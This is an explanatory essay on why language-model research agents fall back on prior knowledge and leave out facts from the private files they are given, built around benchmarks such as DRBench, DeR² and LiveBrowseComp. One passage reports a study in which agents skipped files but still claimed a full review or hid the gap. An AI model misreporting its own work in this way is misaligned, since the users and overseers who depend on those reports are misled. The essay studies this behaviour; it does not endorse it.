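# Why language-model agents fall back on prior knowledge instead of using the private documents they are given

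## What it means for an agent to fall back on prior knowledge

Companies now connect language models to their internal files, mail and chat so that the models can write reports combining general knowledge of a subject with facts only the company holds. Often the reports leave out the company's facts. They are fluent and sensible, but nearly all of their content could have come from the model's training or a public web page. An agent that writes such a report despite having access to the relevant files has fallen back on prior knowledge.

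Much of the evidence on this failure comes from one benchmark, *DRBench* (Abaskohi, Chen, Muñoz-Mármol and colleagues, 2025). It consists of 100 research tasks with known answers about three fictional companies, whose systems are filled with synthetic files. Researchers from ServiceNow, a business software company, and several Canadian universities and institutes built the benchmark and presented it in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

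### A grocery chain and a traceability rule

The first task concerns Lee's Market, an invented supermarket chain with annual revenue of $500 million to $600 million. John Doe, its regulatory affairs manager, wants to know how the chain can use FSMA 204, a US food-traceability rule, to improve food safety and win customers' trust. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) page *FSMA Final Rule on Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods*, firms that make, pack or hold certain foods must keep records at fixed points of the supply chain, such as shipping and receiving. They must link the records to a code for each lot, and normally produce them within 24 hours when the FDA asks. The aim is to get contaminated food off the market faster.

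Abaskohi and colleagues expect a good report on this question to contain six facts. Three are public. One of them is that lot-level records show a grocer which stock will expire first, so that the grocer can discount it in time and throw less away. The other three exist only inside the company:

- Lee's Market tracks 250 high-risk food products as of Q3 2024, affecting 30% of its inventory.
- 85% of its high-risk suppliers, 270 vendors in all, comply with FSMA 204.
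- Food waste fell by 8% in Q2 2024, which saved $1.2 million.

The supplier figure is in an email in the Sent mailbox. The waste figure is in food-safety-regulatory-compliance.pdf, in the middle of a lot of ordinary business prose.

An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 used the waste figure in its answer, citing the 8% and the $1.2 million, and concluded that better inventory control improves safety and saves money. That inference is debatable because the figure doesn't show that traceability caused the drop, but the answer still gives John Doe a number from his own company to use in a meeting.

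A generic report on the same question might explain what lot codes are, recommend staff training and early talks with suppliers, suggest labels that let shoppers look up where their spinach came from, and advise the chain to publicise its compliance. None of that is wrong, and some of it may be good advice, but a rival chain could use the same report unchanged.

### The terms, through the same case

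An *agent* is a language model that works in steps and can call tools. Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026), in *Era by Eon*, describe a program that connects the model to a set of tools. The model requests a tool call, the program runs it and returns the result, and at the end the model composes an answer. For John Doe's question, the model might request a search of the shared drive for "food safety", get back a list of files, and then request one of them. The language model inside the agent is its *backbone model*. Researchers can replace it without changing the rest of the program, which is how Abaskohi and colleagues compared GPT-5 with older and smaller models.

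*Parametric memory* is what the model knows from training. It sits in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of web-search agents, uses the term "intrinsic knowledge" for the same thing and defines it as information encoded in the model before retrieval. A model's parametric memory very likely includes what FSMA 204 is. It also stops at the date of the training data. The rule's compliance date was January 20, 2026, until Congress directed the FDA not to enforce it before July 20, 2028, and a model whose training ended before that change has only the old date to offer. (The web is not a sure remedy. The FDA's page announces the change at the top and still has the old date further down.)

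The *context* is the text the model is given as input when it answers: the question, the description of Lee's Market, the agent's instructions, and whatever the tools have returned so far. A file on the company's drive is not in the context until a tool call or a person puts it there. So "the agent had access to the files" can mean that the waste figure was in the context, or only that the agent had permission to look for it.

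A *private document* is a file, email or chat message that belongs to the user's organisation and is not on the public web. In the task's scenario, the waste PDF is one. *Retrieval* means searching a collection and adding the passages found to the context. The agent writes the search queries itself, so its idea of what matters affects which passages it sees. ServiceNow's *DrBench Enterprise Research Benchmark*, the code and data behind the tasks, lists chat logs, cloud folders, spreadsheets, PDFs, emails and websites as the places where an agent has to look.

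John Doe has given his agent a *deep research* task. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) formalises this kind of task as a loop. At each step the agent chooses to plan, search, read, analyse or synthesise, and adds the result to a running store of plans, evidence and intermediate notes. After the last step, it writes a long report from that store. Simpler retrieval systems put the passages they find almost directly into an answer. A deep research agent may take dozens of steps between the PDF and the finished page, and it can lose a fact at any of them. The paper's definition assumes the sources are web pages, papers and public reports, and DRBench adds the company's own systems.

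The agent fails when it uses general material in place of a company fact. It still needs parametric memory to understand the question and to connect lot codes with spoiled food. Searching the web is also acceptable, since half of the expected facts in this task are public.

An experiment in *The Library Theorem* (2026) shows that a model's prior knowledge can compete with documents it is able to open. The model had to answer questions by looking up entries in an indexed store of pages. When the pages held encyclopedia text, it tended to generate the answer from training instead of reading it off the page, and its accuracy was 43% in a store of 500 items. With numeric content, which it had no memory of, its accuracy at the same store size was 100%.

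A model can fall back on prior knowledge even when the documents are private, if the question is open enough to allow a generic answer. No model learned the food waste of Lee's Market in training, so it would need the files to give that figure. But John Doe asked how to make use of a rule, and a model can write pages on that subject without opening a single file.

### The observation to be explained

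Abaskohi and colleagues first ran their own agent on all 100 tasks, using GPT-4o and allowing up to 15 rounds of research per task. They report that in many cases the agent "relies on prior knowledge or external web content" and does not integrate crucial company information from the files.

That sentence is the observation to be explained, but it is imprecise. It gives no number for the "many cases", and it groups together memory and the web, which are alike only in not being the company's files. A reader of the finished report can't tell which of the two a paragraph on lot codes came from. DRBench directly measures the absence of the private facts. "Prior knowledge" is a plausible interpretation of what filled the gap, but it is less certain than the absence itself.

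The observation is also dated. GPT-4o was already old when the benchmark came out, and GPT-5, which recovered more of the private facts in the same tests, has since had several successors.

Newer models still miss company facts. In September 2026, Gruenbaum and colleagues at Eon, the company that developed their benchmark, tested six models on eight questions about a simulated business. The deciding fact for each question was outside the obvious record. For example, the sales system lists timing as the reason a customer dropped a purchase, but on a recorded call the customer blames an outage. The best agent, running on Claude Fable 5.1, answered correctly in 18 of 24 attempts, while four of the six models did so in at most 6.

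On the hardest questions, the strongest agents appear to have read the record named in the question, found a plausible value there and stopped. This failure is related to falling back on prior knowledge but distinct from it, because the agents took their wrong answers from the company's own data rather than from what they already knew.

### Three ways to arrive at a generic report

Suppose John Doe's report leaves out the waste figure. At least three things could have caused the omission, and each might also explain why agents in general fall back on prior knowledge instead of using the documents they are given.

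The agent may have searched from what it already knew, looking only for material that fit what the model had learned about the topic in training. Abaskohi and colleagues report that their agents issued broad queries on this task, such as "grocery store customer trust" and "food safety best practices", when a targeted search for the regulation would have worked better. Their criticism is about web search. They say that FSMA 204 does not appear in the company's files, and that the agents failed to notice the gap and look for the rule online. (This does not quite fit their own data, since the supplier email they planted names the rule.) The same habit could also weaken searches of the company's files. If the model does not associate food waste with traceability, the agent has no reason to search for it.

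The agent may also have tried to get company data but never reached the file, because the search tool ranked another document higher, the agent ran out of steps, or it could not operate the software. Abaskohi and colleagues also tested a GPT-4.1 agent that had to click and type through a web browser, as an employee would, in at most 50 steps. It did not produce the waste figure. In many runs it ended up repeatedly clicking on irrelevant files and windows, and when an action had no effect, it tended to try the same action again. They think the most likely cause is that the model could not handle unfamiliar tools such as the file browser.

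The remaining possibility is that the agent read the document, including the sentence about waste, and still wrote a generic report. A mild form of this occurred in another Lee's Market task, about personalised marketing. An agent running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B reported that 85% of transactions are linked to loyalty accounts but left out that the figure was for Q2 2024, and the benchmark counted the fact as missed. GPT-5 included the date and received credit. The example is weak because the Llama agent did use the company's data and omitted only a detail, but it shows that an agent can find a fact without reporting it in full.

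These explanations can overlap within one run. For example, an agent may miss the right file because it wrote a vague query from memory. It is still useful to distinguish the explanations because they call for different fixes. Pasting the waste PDF straight into the context solves the problem for an agent that searched badly or got lost among the applications, but not for one that reads documents and then writes from memory. The record of the run also helps tell the explanations apart, because it shows which queries the agent sent and which files it opened, while the finished report shows neither.

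### Why the failure is easy to miss

A generic report can still score well for quality. On the FSMA 204 task, agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, found none of the six expected facts in three runs, yet their reports scored 0.886 out of 1. GPT-5 found between one and two of the six on average and scored 0.936. A language model assigns the quality score by rating such things as depth, relevance and completeness. Abaskohi and colleagues give this judge the report, the question and a description of the reader, but not the company's files. It can therefore check whether a report looks complete, but not whether it leaves out facts from those files.

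John Doe is in much the same position. He asked for the report because he had not gone through the drive, the chat and the mailboxes himself. He will notice that the waste figure is missing only if he happens to remember it, because an omission leaves no false statement for him to catch.

A file name in brackets after a claim is poor evidence that the agent read the file. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) tracked which documents two agents opened while researching on the web. The agent running on the model Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited, and the agent running on Sonnet 5 opened 2% of those it cited. For the rest, the Luna agent worked from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. These documents were web pages, and the shares may well be different for company files.

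An agent's own account of its work is not dependable either. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve recent models sets of files to review. Every set was small enough to fit in the model's context, and a file counted as touched if the agent saw a single line unique to it. Agents still left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final response either claimed a full review or did not disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read everything. The tasks were reviews of code, mathematical proofs and a software team's backlog. The study did not test whether models filled in from memory, so its results are evidence of how honestly agents report their reading, but not of where their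 text comes from.

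## How injected facts measure the use of private documents

Scoring a report for missing company facts requires a list of the facts it should contain. A real company has no such list, because someone would have to read every file to write it. Abaskohi and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing the facts first and then building the company's files around them.

An *injected fact*, or "injected insight" in the paper, is a private fact that the researchers have written into a synthetic file. Each task also has a few public facts from a web page. The injected and public facts together are the task's *reference facts*, and an agent's main score is the share of them that appears in its report.

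### Building a company around its facts

Language models wrote most of the material, and human annotators chose among the drafts and corrected them. The process starts with a company and an employee. The three companies are Lee's Market, MediConn Solutions (a virtual healthcare provider) and Elexion Automotive (an electric car maker). Each company is described by its market position and competitors, and each employee by their role and responsibilities. The agent receives this background with the question.

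The annotators then chose one public page per task, looking for dated articles and industry reports, which they expected to stay stable. For John Doe's traceability question, they picked an article from the trade publication Grocery Dive. A model extracted the main business points from each page (it was prompted for three), and reviewers checked them. These points became the public reference facts.

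A model then proposed three questions that the employee might ask, and annotators selected and refined one. The web page had to answer only part of the question, so company facts could supply the rest. Five expert annotators later reviewed the questions for the first 15 tasks and approved them in 72 of 75 votes.

A model wrote the private facts as pairs of questions and answers. The food-waste figure, for example, answered a question about how far Lee's Market had reduced waste as of Q2 2024. The prompt specifies answers of five to twelve words that include a number. The model wrote *distractors* in the same way. These are equally specific facts about the company that don't help with the task, such as facts about staffing or the cost of buildings. Distractors outnumber private facts by about two to one. The traceability task has three private facts and seven distractors, and a task about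 chatbots has 16 private facts and 33 distractors.

Finally, each private fact and each distractor went into a file. For a PDF, a model wrote an outline, then one paragraph of four or five sentences that paraphrased the fact. It filled the other sections with business prose on related topics. For an email or a chat message, it invented colleagues who would plausibly discuss the subject. Spreadsheets are easier to search because the model had to make the important row stand out by giving it the largest value or the most recent date. Annotators spot-checked the files for coherence and contradictions.

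A script distributes the files among four applications: Nextcloud for shared documents, Mattermost for chat, an email server with the Roundcube mail program, and FileBrowser, which stands in for the employee's own computer. All four run in one software container, so every test can start from the same state. A person can use them through web pages, and an agent can also call them directly from code.

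The 100 tasks cover ten business areas, such as sales, compliance and cybersecurity, and include 1,093 reference facts. Abaskohi and colleagues do not say how many of these are private. A task averages about ten supporting files of roughly five paragraphs each, so a person could read them all in under an hour. Real shared drives are far larger and messier, so an agent that misses a fact in these files does so under fairly easy conditions.

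### From a report to a score

The instructions in ServiceNow's code repository require an agent to submit the full text of its report and a list of its claims with their citations. Abaskohi and colleagues score recall on the list. If an agent submits only prose, a language model first splits it into claims and leaves out those without a citation.

*Insight recall* is the fraction of a task's reference facts that are found in the claims. For each reference fact, GPT-4o picks the closest claim and judges, yes or no, whether it matches. The wording may differ, but GPT-4o is instructed to be strict and reject partial matches.

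The judge reads only the first claims on the list, up to the number of reference facts plus five, so it reads at most eleven for the traceability task, which has six reference facts. The cap stops an agent from collecting every fact by accident by copying whole files into its report. In early experiments without the cap, several agents reached almost 100% recall this way. That figure presumably covers only company facts, since copying company files can't produce facts from a trade magazine. Those agents evidently had access to the facts but had no reason to choose among them.

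Three other scores accompany recall:

- *Distractor avoidance* is 100% minus the share of distractors that appear in the claims.
- *Factuality* is the share of claims that their cited sources support. A claim fails automatically if it has no citation or cites a source that doesn't exist. For the rest, a program fetches the five passages of the cited document most similar to the claim, and the judge decides whether they support it.
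- *Report quality* is the average of the judge's ratings on six criteria, each from 1 to 10.

The benchmark's overall score is the harmonic mean of recall (R), distractor avoidance (D), factuality (F) and report quality (Q), which equals 4 ÷ (1/R + 1/D + 1/F + 1/Q). A low value for any of the four reduces this score much more than it would reduce an ordinary average. The basic GPT-4o agent, for example, scored 13.18% for recall, 95.76% for distractor avoidance, 58.04% for factuality and 88.23% for report quality. The ordinary average of these scores is 63.8%, but their harmonic mean is 34.8%.

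### One task, fact by fact

In task DR0002, for example, the question is how personalisation can drive retail sales and which strategies would suit the Lee's Market chain. Answers are scored against seven reference facts, four from the company's files and three from an article by the consulting firm BCG.

| Reference fact | Kind | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% of online customers used personalised recommendations, which raised average order value by 25% | Private | Found | Found |
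| The loyalty programme had 1.2 million members in Q3 2024 | Private | Found | Missed |
| Loyalty accounts covered 85% of transactions in Q2 2024 | Private | Found | Missed |
| Online sales rose 12% in Q2 2024 from a year earlier | Private | Missed | Missed |
| Leaders in personalised marketing grow about 10 percentage points faster than peers, with $570 billion in extra sales available | Public | Missed | Missed |
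| Personalised promotions can return three times as much as mass promotions, yet many retailers give them under 5% of the promotion budget | Public | Missed | Missed |
| Retail media (advertising space sold by retailers) grows about 25% a year, and loyalty data makes product recommendations more precise | Public | Missed | Missed |

GPT-5 found three of the seven facts, a recall of 43%. All three were private company facts, so it found 75% of the four company facts and none of the three public ones. Llama found one company fact, which is 14% of all the facts and 25% of the company facts. Recall on the company facts is the better measure of whether an agent used the files.

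An agent can use company data without earning credit for it. For the online sales figure, which GPT-5 missed, the closest claim in its list was an estimate that order values could rise by about 11.25%. The agent had multiplied the 45% of customers who used recommendations by the 25% increase in their orders. This was a somewhat doubtful use of company data, and it earned no credit because the result isn't the fact on the list. GPT-5 also reported how much loyalty members spent in two successive quarters, which helped it match the membership figure but earned no further credit.

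The cap may have lowered both agents' recall scores. With seven reference facts, the judge reads twelve claims. GPT-5's report contained 20 and Llama's 17, so if the cap worked as described, the judge skipped eight of GPT-5's claims and five of Llama's when scoring recall. Abaskohi and colleagues don't say whether any of the skipped claims contained a reference fact.

### How far to trust the judge

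The measurement depends on one language model to classify whether two sentences have the same content. To check the model's classifications, Abaskohi and colleagues asked four people to decide whether claims from the agents' reports appeared in the lists of reference facts. Across 264 claims, the people and the model agreed 91.3% of the time.

That percentage slightly overstates the judge's reliability. Most claims match no reference fact, so two raters who usually answer "no" will agree often even if neither reads carefully. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The kappa here was 0.683. Chance agreement, calculated from the two published numbers, was about 73%. The judge did clearly better than that, but it still disagreed with the human raters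 on about 23 claims, in a sample where true matches were probably rare.

When Llama 3.1 405B replaced GPT-4o as judge on a subset of 15 tasks, recall fell by less than one percentage point for each of the five models tested. The score can therefore separate GPT-5 from GPT-4o, but it can't reliably rank similar agents that differ by only a point or two.

To test whether the judge misses facts that an agent has reworded, the authors rewrote the fact about 250 high-risk food products in three ways, and the judge gave the same result each time. In a similar test with ten reports over four runs, they found a variance of 0.0017, which they call extremely low. If they measured recall on a scale from 0 to 1, that variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about four percentage points, which is small for an agent that scores 40% but more of a concern for one that scores 14%.

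The experiment also doesn't test the more common problem of incomplete facts, because the rewritten versions kept every element: the product count, the share of inventory and the quarter. Llama's undated claim about loyalty accounts got a recall score of zero, the same as if the agent had never opened the file. This strict rule is defensible because a business figure without its date can mislead, but it means that low scores sometimes overstate how much agents neglect the files.

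Abaskohi and colleagues concede that the cap may seem arbitrary. They reply that earlier benchmarks had no defence against copying, that the cap proved essential in practice, and that allowing five extra claims leaves room for reasonable findings missing from the list. They also admit that the cap limits how far they can reward an agent for finding something useful and unexpected. Their arguments justify having a cap but don't show that five is the right number, and the researchers publish no results for other values.

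### What the GPT-4o agent's scores look like

The authors based their remark about prior knowledge and web content on tests of six versions of their GPT-4o agent, which differed in how the agent planned its research. Recall ranged from 13.2% to 16.0%, distractor avoidance from 95.8% to 97.1%, and report quality from 87.5% to 90.1%. The reports scored well on quality and contained almost no irrelevant company data, but they included only about one in seven of the reference facts.

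A report with no company facts at all would score 100% on distractor avoidance, since it would contain no distractors. The GPT-4o-mini reports on traceability that contained none of the six reference facts still avoided 95% of the distractors. Abaskohi and colleagues interpret the high distractor avoidance as robustness against misleading or irrelevant information, but one would also expect a high score from a generic report.

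The GPT-4o agent was somewhat selective, though. In its runs with detailed planning, it reported about 18% of the useful company facts and only about 4% of the distractors. Part of that selectivity may come from the search tool. When the authors plotted one task's facts by similarity of meaning, the useful ones lay nearer the question than the distractors did, so a search by similarity would tend to leave out the distractors before the model had to choose.

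The recall figures are less precise than their two decimal places suggest. The paper reports a recall of 13.18% for the GPT-4o agent without planning in one table and 16.23% in another, labels both as results on the full benchmark, and doesn't explain the discrepancy. This three-point gap is slightly larger than the spread among the six planning versions, so differences of that size are weak evidence that one version is better than another.

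### Company facts and public facts

Recall covers both facts found in company files and facts found on the web. Abaskohi and colleagues report the two separately for nine models, in runs where the agent first made a detailed research plan. The share of company facts recovered ranged from 0.182 for GPT-4o to 0.597 for GPT-5. Every model recovered 0.0 of the public facts.

The overall score therefore understates how much the agents used the files. In the same planning mode, GPT-5's overall recall was 37.5%, but its recall of company facts was about 60%. Much of its apparent neglect of the files comes from missing public facts. The distinction matters less for GPT-4o, which missed more than four in five company facts.

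The public facts also limit the score an agent can reach from the private documents alone. An agent that found every private fact and no public fact would score 50% on the traceability task and 57% on the personalisation task. A few tasks about electric cars have only one private fact. If such a task also has three public facts, an agent that found only the private fact would score 25%.

The authors' conclusion from the zeros, that no agent successfully sourced external knowledge, is broader than the published answers to the personalisation task support. GPT-5's list included two figures that it attributed to external sources: an average sales increase of 3.8% for grocers with data-driven loyalty campaigns, and a revenue gain of 5% to 15% from personalisation at the checkout. Neither figure counted because neither was in the BCG article.

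To score on a public fact, an agent must find the page that the annotators chose, or another with the same content, then pick the same points and reproduce each one fully. The public facts are also longer than the private ones. The full promotions fact includes the threefold return, the budget share, and the example of a chain that raised its spending on personalised offers from 1% to 10% and gained $250 million in sales. An agent could give sound public evidence and still match none of this. The zeros are better evidence that the agents missed the chosen articles than that they learned nothing from the web.

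The split is also inconsistent between models. If a model found no public facts, its overall recall should equal its recall of company facts multiplied by the share of reference facts that are private. GPT-5's two figures imply that this share is about 63%, while GPT-4o's (16.0% overall and 18.2% for company facts) imply 88%. Both models were tested on the same benchmark, so the figures probably come from different sets of runs. The paper states that the split uses whatever results were available for each model. This makes the exact size of the correction uncertain, though not its direction.

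### What filled the gap

Recall does not show where an agent got the sentences it wrote in place of the missing facts, and their source can be hard to trace. In the personalisation task, for example, Llama claimed that retailers "have seen a consistent 25% increase in revenue" because of advanced personalisation. The judge picked this claim as the closest match for two of the public facts and rejected it both times. The claim could come from a web page or from training. It could also be the company's own figure, the 25% rise in order value, turned into a statement about the whole industry. If so, the agent read the private file but garbled the fact so that it looks like general knowledge.

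The factuality score partly shows where a report's content came from, because it checks each claim against its cited source. In the basic GPT-4o agent's reports, 58% of claims passed. A report written from memory, without citing sources, would score zero, so memory alone can't explain these reports. Much of the text more likely came from web pages. But a claim would also pass if the model wrote it from memory and then cited a page that happened to agree.

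The failed claims are no easier to interpret. The model may have invented the content, remembered it correctly without a source, misread a document or cited the wrong one. The supporting passage may also not have been among the five that the program fetched. Abaskohi and colleagues report factuality by model and by task, but not separately for claims that cite company files and claims that cite web pages. That breakdown would have shown how much of each report was at least attributed to company data.

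Recall also does not measure *use* in the ordinary sense, because a fact on the list of claims counts even if the recommendations in the full report would have been the same without it. When GPT-5 mentions that food waste fell by 8%, the score shows only that the figure appears in the report, so John Doe still has to judge whether it changed the advice.

### The missing test without documents

In a *closed-book test*, the model answers the same question without any documents or tools. This is the direct way to find out how much of a report comes from memory, but Abaskohi and colleagues report no such test.

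Because the numbers in the injected facts are invented, a model could once match them only by a lucky guess. ServiceNow has since put the task data online, where the developers of later models may have collected it for training. A newer model that reports the 8% fall in food waste could, in principle, have learned that figure from the benchmark data during training.

A closed-book test would be more useful for the rest of the report. GPT-4o could write one report on FSMA 204 with the files and the web, and another with neither. If the two made mostly the same points, prior knowledge would be a good explanation of the first report. If they differed and the first report's extra points matched web pages, the web would be the better explanation.

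Ying, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox*, use the closed-book test to select their questions. Their benchmark, DeR², consists of theoretical science problems that doctoral students derived from papers published between 2023 and 2025. Each problem comes with an answer, a list of the concepts needed to reach it, and a fixed set of documents, 6.5 on average. Some documents explain the concepts, and others are on the same topic but don't help. No document is allowed to contain the answer.

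A problem had to pass two checks to be included. First, a model without web access, such as DeepSeek-R1, tried the problem three times with no help and had to fail every time. Second, the model tried three more times with the list of concepts and had to succeed at least once and fail at least once. The first check screens out problems the model can solve from memory, and the second screens out those it can't solve even with the right knowledge. The second check normally provides the concepts rather than the documents, so it doesn't establish that a model can solve the problem by reading the documents.

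They then tested 14 newer models in four settings. The averages were:

| What the model received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The problem only | 55.9% |
| The problem and the list of concepts | 75.4% |
| The problem and the relevant documents | 62.9% |
| The problem, the relevant documents and the unhelpful ones | 51.2% |

The first row shows a weakness in the method. Each problem was selected after a model failed it three times in a row, yet the newer models solved more than half of them without any documents. Some problems may have been selected by chance, since a model that solves a problem 30% of the time will still fail it three times in a row about a third of the time. The newer models may also reason better, or their training data may include the source papers. A question that one model can't answer from memory may be easy for the next, so each new model needs its own closed-book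 test.

The differences between the rows are more useful because they separate failures that an ordinary test would combine. Accuracy falls by 12.5 points when models have to find the concepts in relevant documents instead of receiving them as a list. It falls by another 11.7 points when unhelpful documents are added to the relevant ones. Of the 14 models, 12 were less accurate with the full set of documents than with none. Ying and colleagues suggest that the documents lead a model to abandon its own workable reasoning without building a sound argument from the evidence.

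They also checked which concepts appeared in the reasoning of five of the models. The models used about 28% of the concepts that the reference solutions required, whether they had the full set of documents, only the relevant ones, or none. This seems to show models reasoning from prior knowledge even with the documents in context, but the measure is coarse. Accuracy was several points higher with only the relevant documents than with none, so the documents must have helped in ways that the concept count missed.

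The low accuracy with documents may also partly reflect missing text rather than a failure to use it. To fit the material into every model, the researchers used a program that cuts the middle out of long texts, with a default limit of 30,000 characters. Many theoretical papers are longer than that, so in some runs the necessary passage may never have reached the model.

The same four settings could be adapted to John Doe's question. An agent would answer it first with no facts or files, then with a short list of the three company facts, then with the three relevant files, and finally with all ten files. A drop in performance between the list and the three files would suggest trouble extracting facts from prose, and a drop between three files and ten would suggest trouble choosing among documents. The first run would provide the generic report for comparison.

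DeR²'s rule for accepting questions would not work for John Doe's question. DeR² requires a single checkable answer, which his open question lacks, and it discards any problem the test model can solve without documents. His question would be discarded on that ground too, unless failure were defined as leaving out company facts, which insight recall already measures.

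## The view that agents search from what they already know

When an agent receives a question on a familiar topic, its backbone model can write a passable answer before the agent opens any files. One explanation for generic reports is that this early answer guides the rest of the agent's work. On this view, the agent writes queries that fit the answer, counts agreeing results as confirmation, and stops when it has enough of them. It never searches for facts the model wouldn't predict, and any that turn up anyway have no obvious place in the report.

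John Doe's agent, for example, could find plenty about lot codes, supplier records and recalls, and complete a report before it found any file on food waste.

This view explains why the reports read well, why they can cite sources and still be generic, and why permission to search the files isn't enough. It also implies that agents form an answer before they gather evidence. *LiveBrowseComp* tests that claim on web-search agents by taking away their tools, then taking away the useful documents, and finally tracing where their queries come from.

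### Three tests of web-search agents

Most of the tests use BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions with short, public answers that normally take a lot of browsing to find. A typical question combines obscure clues, such as a three-day event in 2002 and a graduation ceremony in 2003, and asks for the name of the institution that held them.

In the closed-book test, the researchers told each model to make its best guess when uncertain. Each model had four attempts per question, and a question counted as solved if any attempt was correct. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 20.4%. The average across six models and four benchmarks was 38.9%.

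*Think Big, Search Small* (2026) reports a similar check on 3,869 questions from search benchmarks. Without retrieval, DeepSeek's answers exactly matched the reference answers for 36.65% of the questions, and Qwen3-32B's did for 18.58%. The paper attributes DeepSeek's score to overlap between the benchmarks and the model's training data. *LiveBrowseComp* argues that broad knowledge of the world could produce such scores even if no question had leaked. This distinction matters for company files because leaked questions distort only benchmark scores, whereas a model uses its broad knowledge in every task.

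A closed-book score shows that memory could supply an answer, but not that an agent with tools relies on it. For the next test, the researchers kept the search tool but removed the evidence. They used BrowseComp-Plus, which pairs a subset of the questions with a fixed library of documents and labels each document by whether it supports the answer. They built the search index without the supporting documents, so the agents could find only irrelevant documents and ones that looked relevant but didn't help.

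| Model | Solved without tools | Solved by searching with the evidence removed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

The researchers conclude that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses and struggle to proceed when they find no confirmation. The results are consistent with this, but they count against the cruder view that memory simply overrides whatever an agent reads. If it did, the agents would have kept the 26.1% they scored without tools, but they got questions wrong that they could have answered correctly from memory.

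Different instructions may account for part of the drop. The closed-book prompt told models to commit to a best guess, while the default prompt for search agents told them to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that followed both prompts would guess more often in the closed-book test, and some of those guesses would be right. The comparison therefore probably overstates the harm from searching itself.

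The last test traced the key information in each query to where it first appeared. A query counted as originating in the model if that information first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and as originating in retrieval if it first appeared in a search result. For every model analysed, more than half the queries originated in the model. The share rose above 60% late in the runs, although an agent that follows leads should depend less on its own ideas as it collects documents.

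This measure is somewhat broad. If an agent reads two pages, infers a name that neither mentions, and searches for it, the query counts as the model's own even though the inference came from the documents. Proposing candidates and checking them is also a sensible way to solve a BrowseComp puzzle, so a high share isn't necessarily a fault.

The researchers also measured how often agents used evidence for the correct answer after a search returned it. They counted the evidence as used if it appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. The rate ranged from 24.7% for GLM 5.1 to 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2. The agents usually didn't use the right document even after retrieving it, which is harder to excuse than the origin of their queries.

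### Searching with an empty memory

The experiment closest to John Doe's problem used questions that models could not answer from memory, just as they cannot recall a company's figures. The researchers wrote 335 questions, each depending on a fact published in the previous 90 days. They drew the facts from records of subjects such as minor films, software vulnerabilities and earthquakes, and excluded anything widely reported. Without tools, all 11 models scored below 2%.

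With web search, the models scored between 28.0% and 43.2% on the new questions, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The drop ranged from about 14 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to about 36 for Seed 2.0. People using only web search solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones, so the new questions don't seem to be harder for someone who has to look everything up. Much of the models' advantage on BrowseComp apparently came from prior knowledge.

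The same experiment also gives a reason to doubt that the view extends to private facts. On BrowseComp, agents finished many questions after very few searches, as one would expect if they were checking answers they already had. On LiveBrowseComp, they finished far fewer questions that quickly, and the runs got longer. *LiveBrowseComp* describes the longer searches as more exploratory. If agents explore more when they don't already know the answer, they should search a company's files thoroughly when asked about that company.

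The format of the questions may explain why the agent often doesn't identify what information it lacks. When a puzzle has one short answer and the model can't recall it, the gap is obvious, but John Doe's open question doesn't require the agent to identify what is missing.

### Familiar content and unread pages

The lookup experiment in *The Library Theorem* compares familiar and unfamiliar content more directly. Zachary Mainen gave GPT-4o-mini a key and had it find the matching value in a store with ten entries per page. The model could see a page only by calling a tool and had to submit the value at the end. In one version, a single index listed all the pages. In another, the model had to consult an index of sections, then an index of the pages in one section.

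Mainen filled the store with three kinds of content: random four-letter strings, numbers, and one-sentence encyclopedia facts under headwords such as "abattoir" and "acetylene".

| Content | Index | 100 entries | 200 entries | 500 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | Two levels | 100% | 95% | 90% |
| Numbers | Two levels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Encyclopedia facts | Two levels | 90% | 27% | 43% |
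| Encyclopedia facts | One level | 100% | 100% | 90% |

When the agent had 200 encyclopedia entries and a two-level index, 22 of 30 runs used up their budget of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). The median run opened no page of entries. Mainen attributes this to the model's familiarity with the subject.

The last row of the table complicates this explanation. The encyclopedia facts were just as familiar when the index had one level, yet the model almost always found the right answer, so familiarity alone didn't cause the failure. The model may rely on memory when it needs more steps to reach a document. But it may also have had trouble navigating the two levels of alphabetical headwords, since running out of tokens, unlike submitting a remembered answer, doesn't show that it relied on memory. Testing the model on invented encyclopedia entries, similar in form but unfamiliar,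 would help to separate these explanations.

The results for the numbers also show that a model can read a page whose content it could have guessed. Item 247 had the value 247, and so on, but the model opened exactly one page every time. Mainen repeated parts of the experiment with the much stronger GPT-5.4, but only on random strings, so the encyclopedia result comes from one small, old model.

### Early research on knowledge conflicts

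A *knowledge conflict* occurs when the context contradicts the model's parametric memory. Researchers can easily create one by choosing a fact stored in that memory, giving the model a document with a false version of the fact, and asking about it. Several years of such experiments have produced contradictory results about which source determines the model's answer.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reviews a 2021 experiment in which Shayne Longpre and colleagues took passages that answered a question and replaced the correct name with a wrong one. Across seven models, the answer still came from training about 47% of the time. This work established the idea that models rely on what they have memorised even when a passage contradicts it, and *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) cites it for that point.

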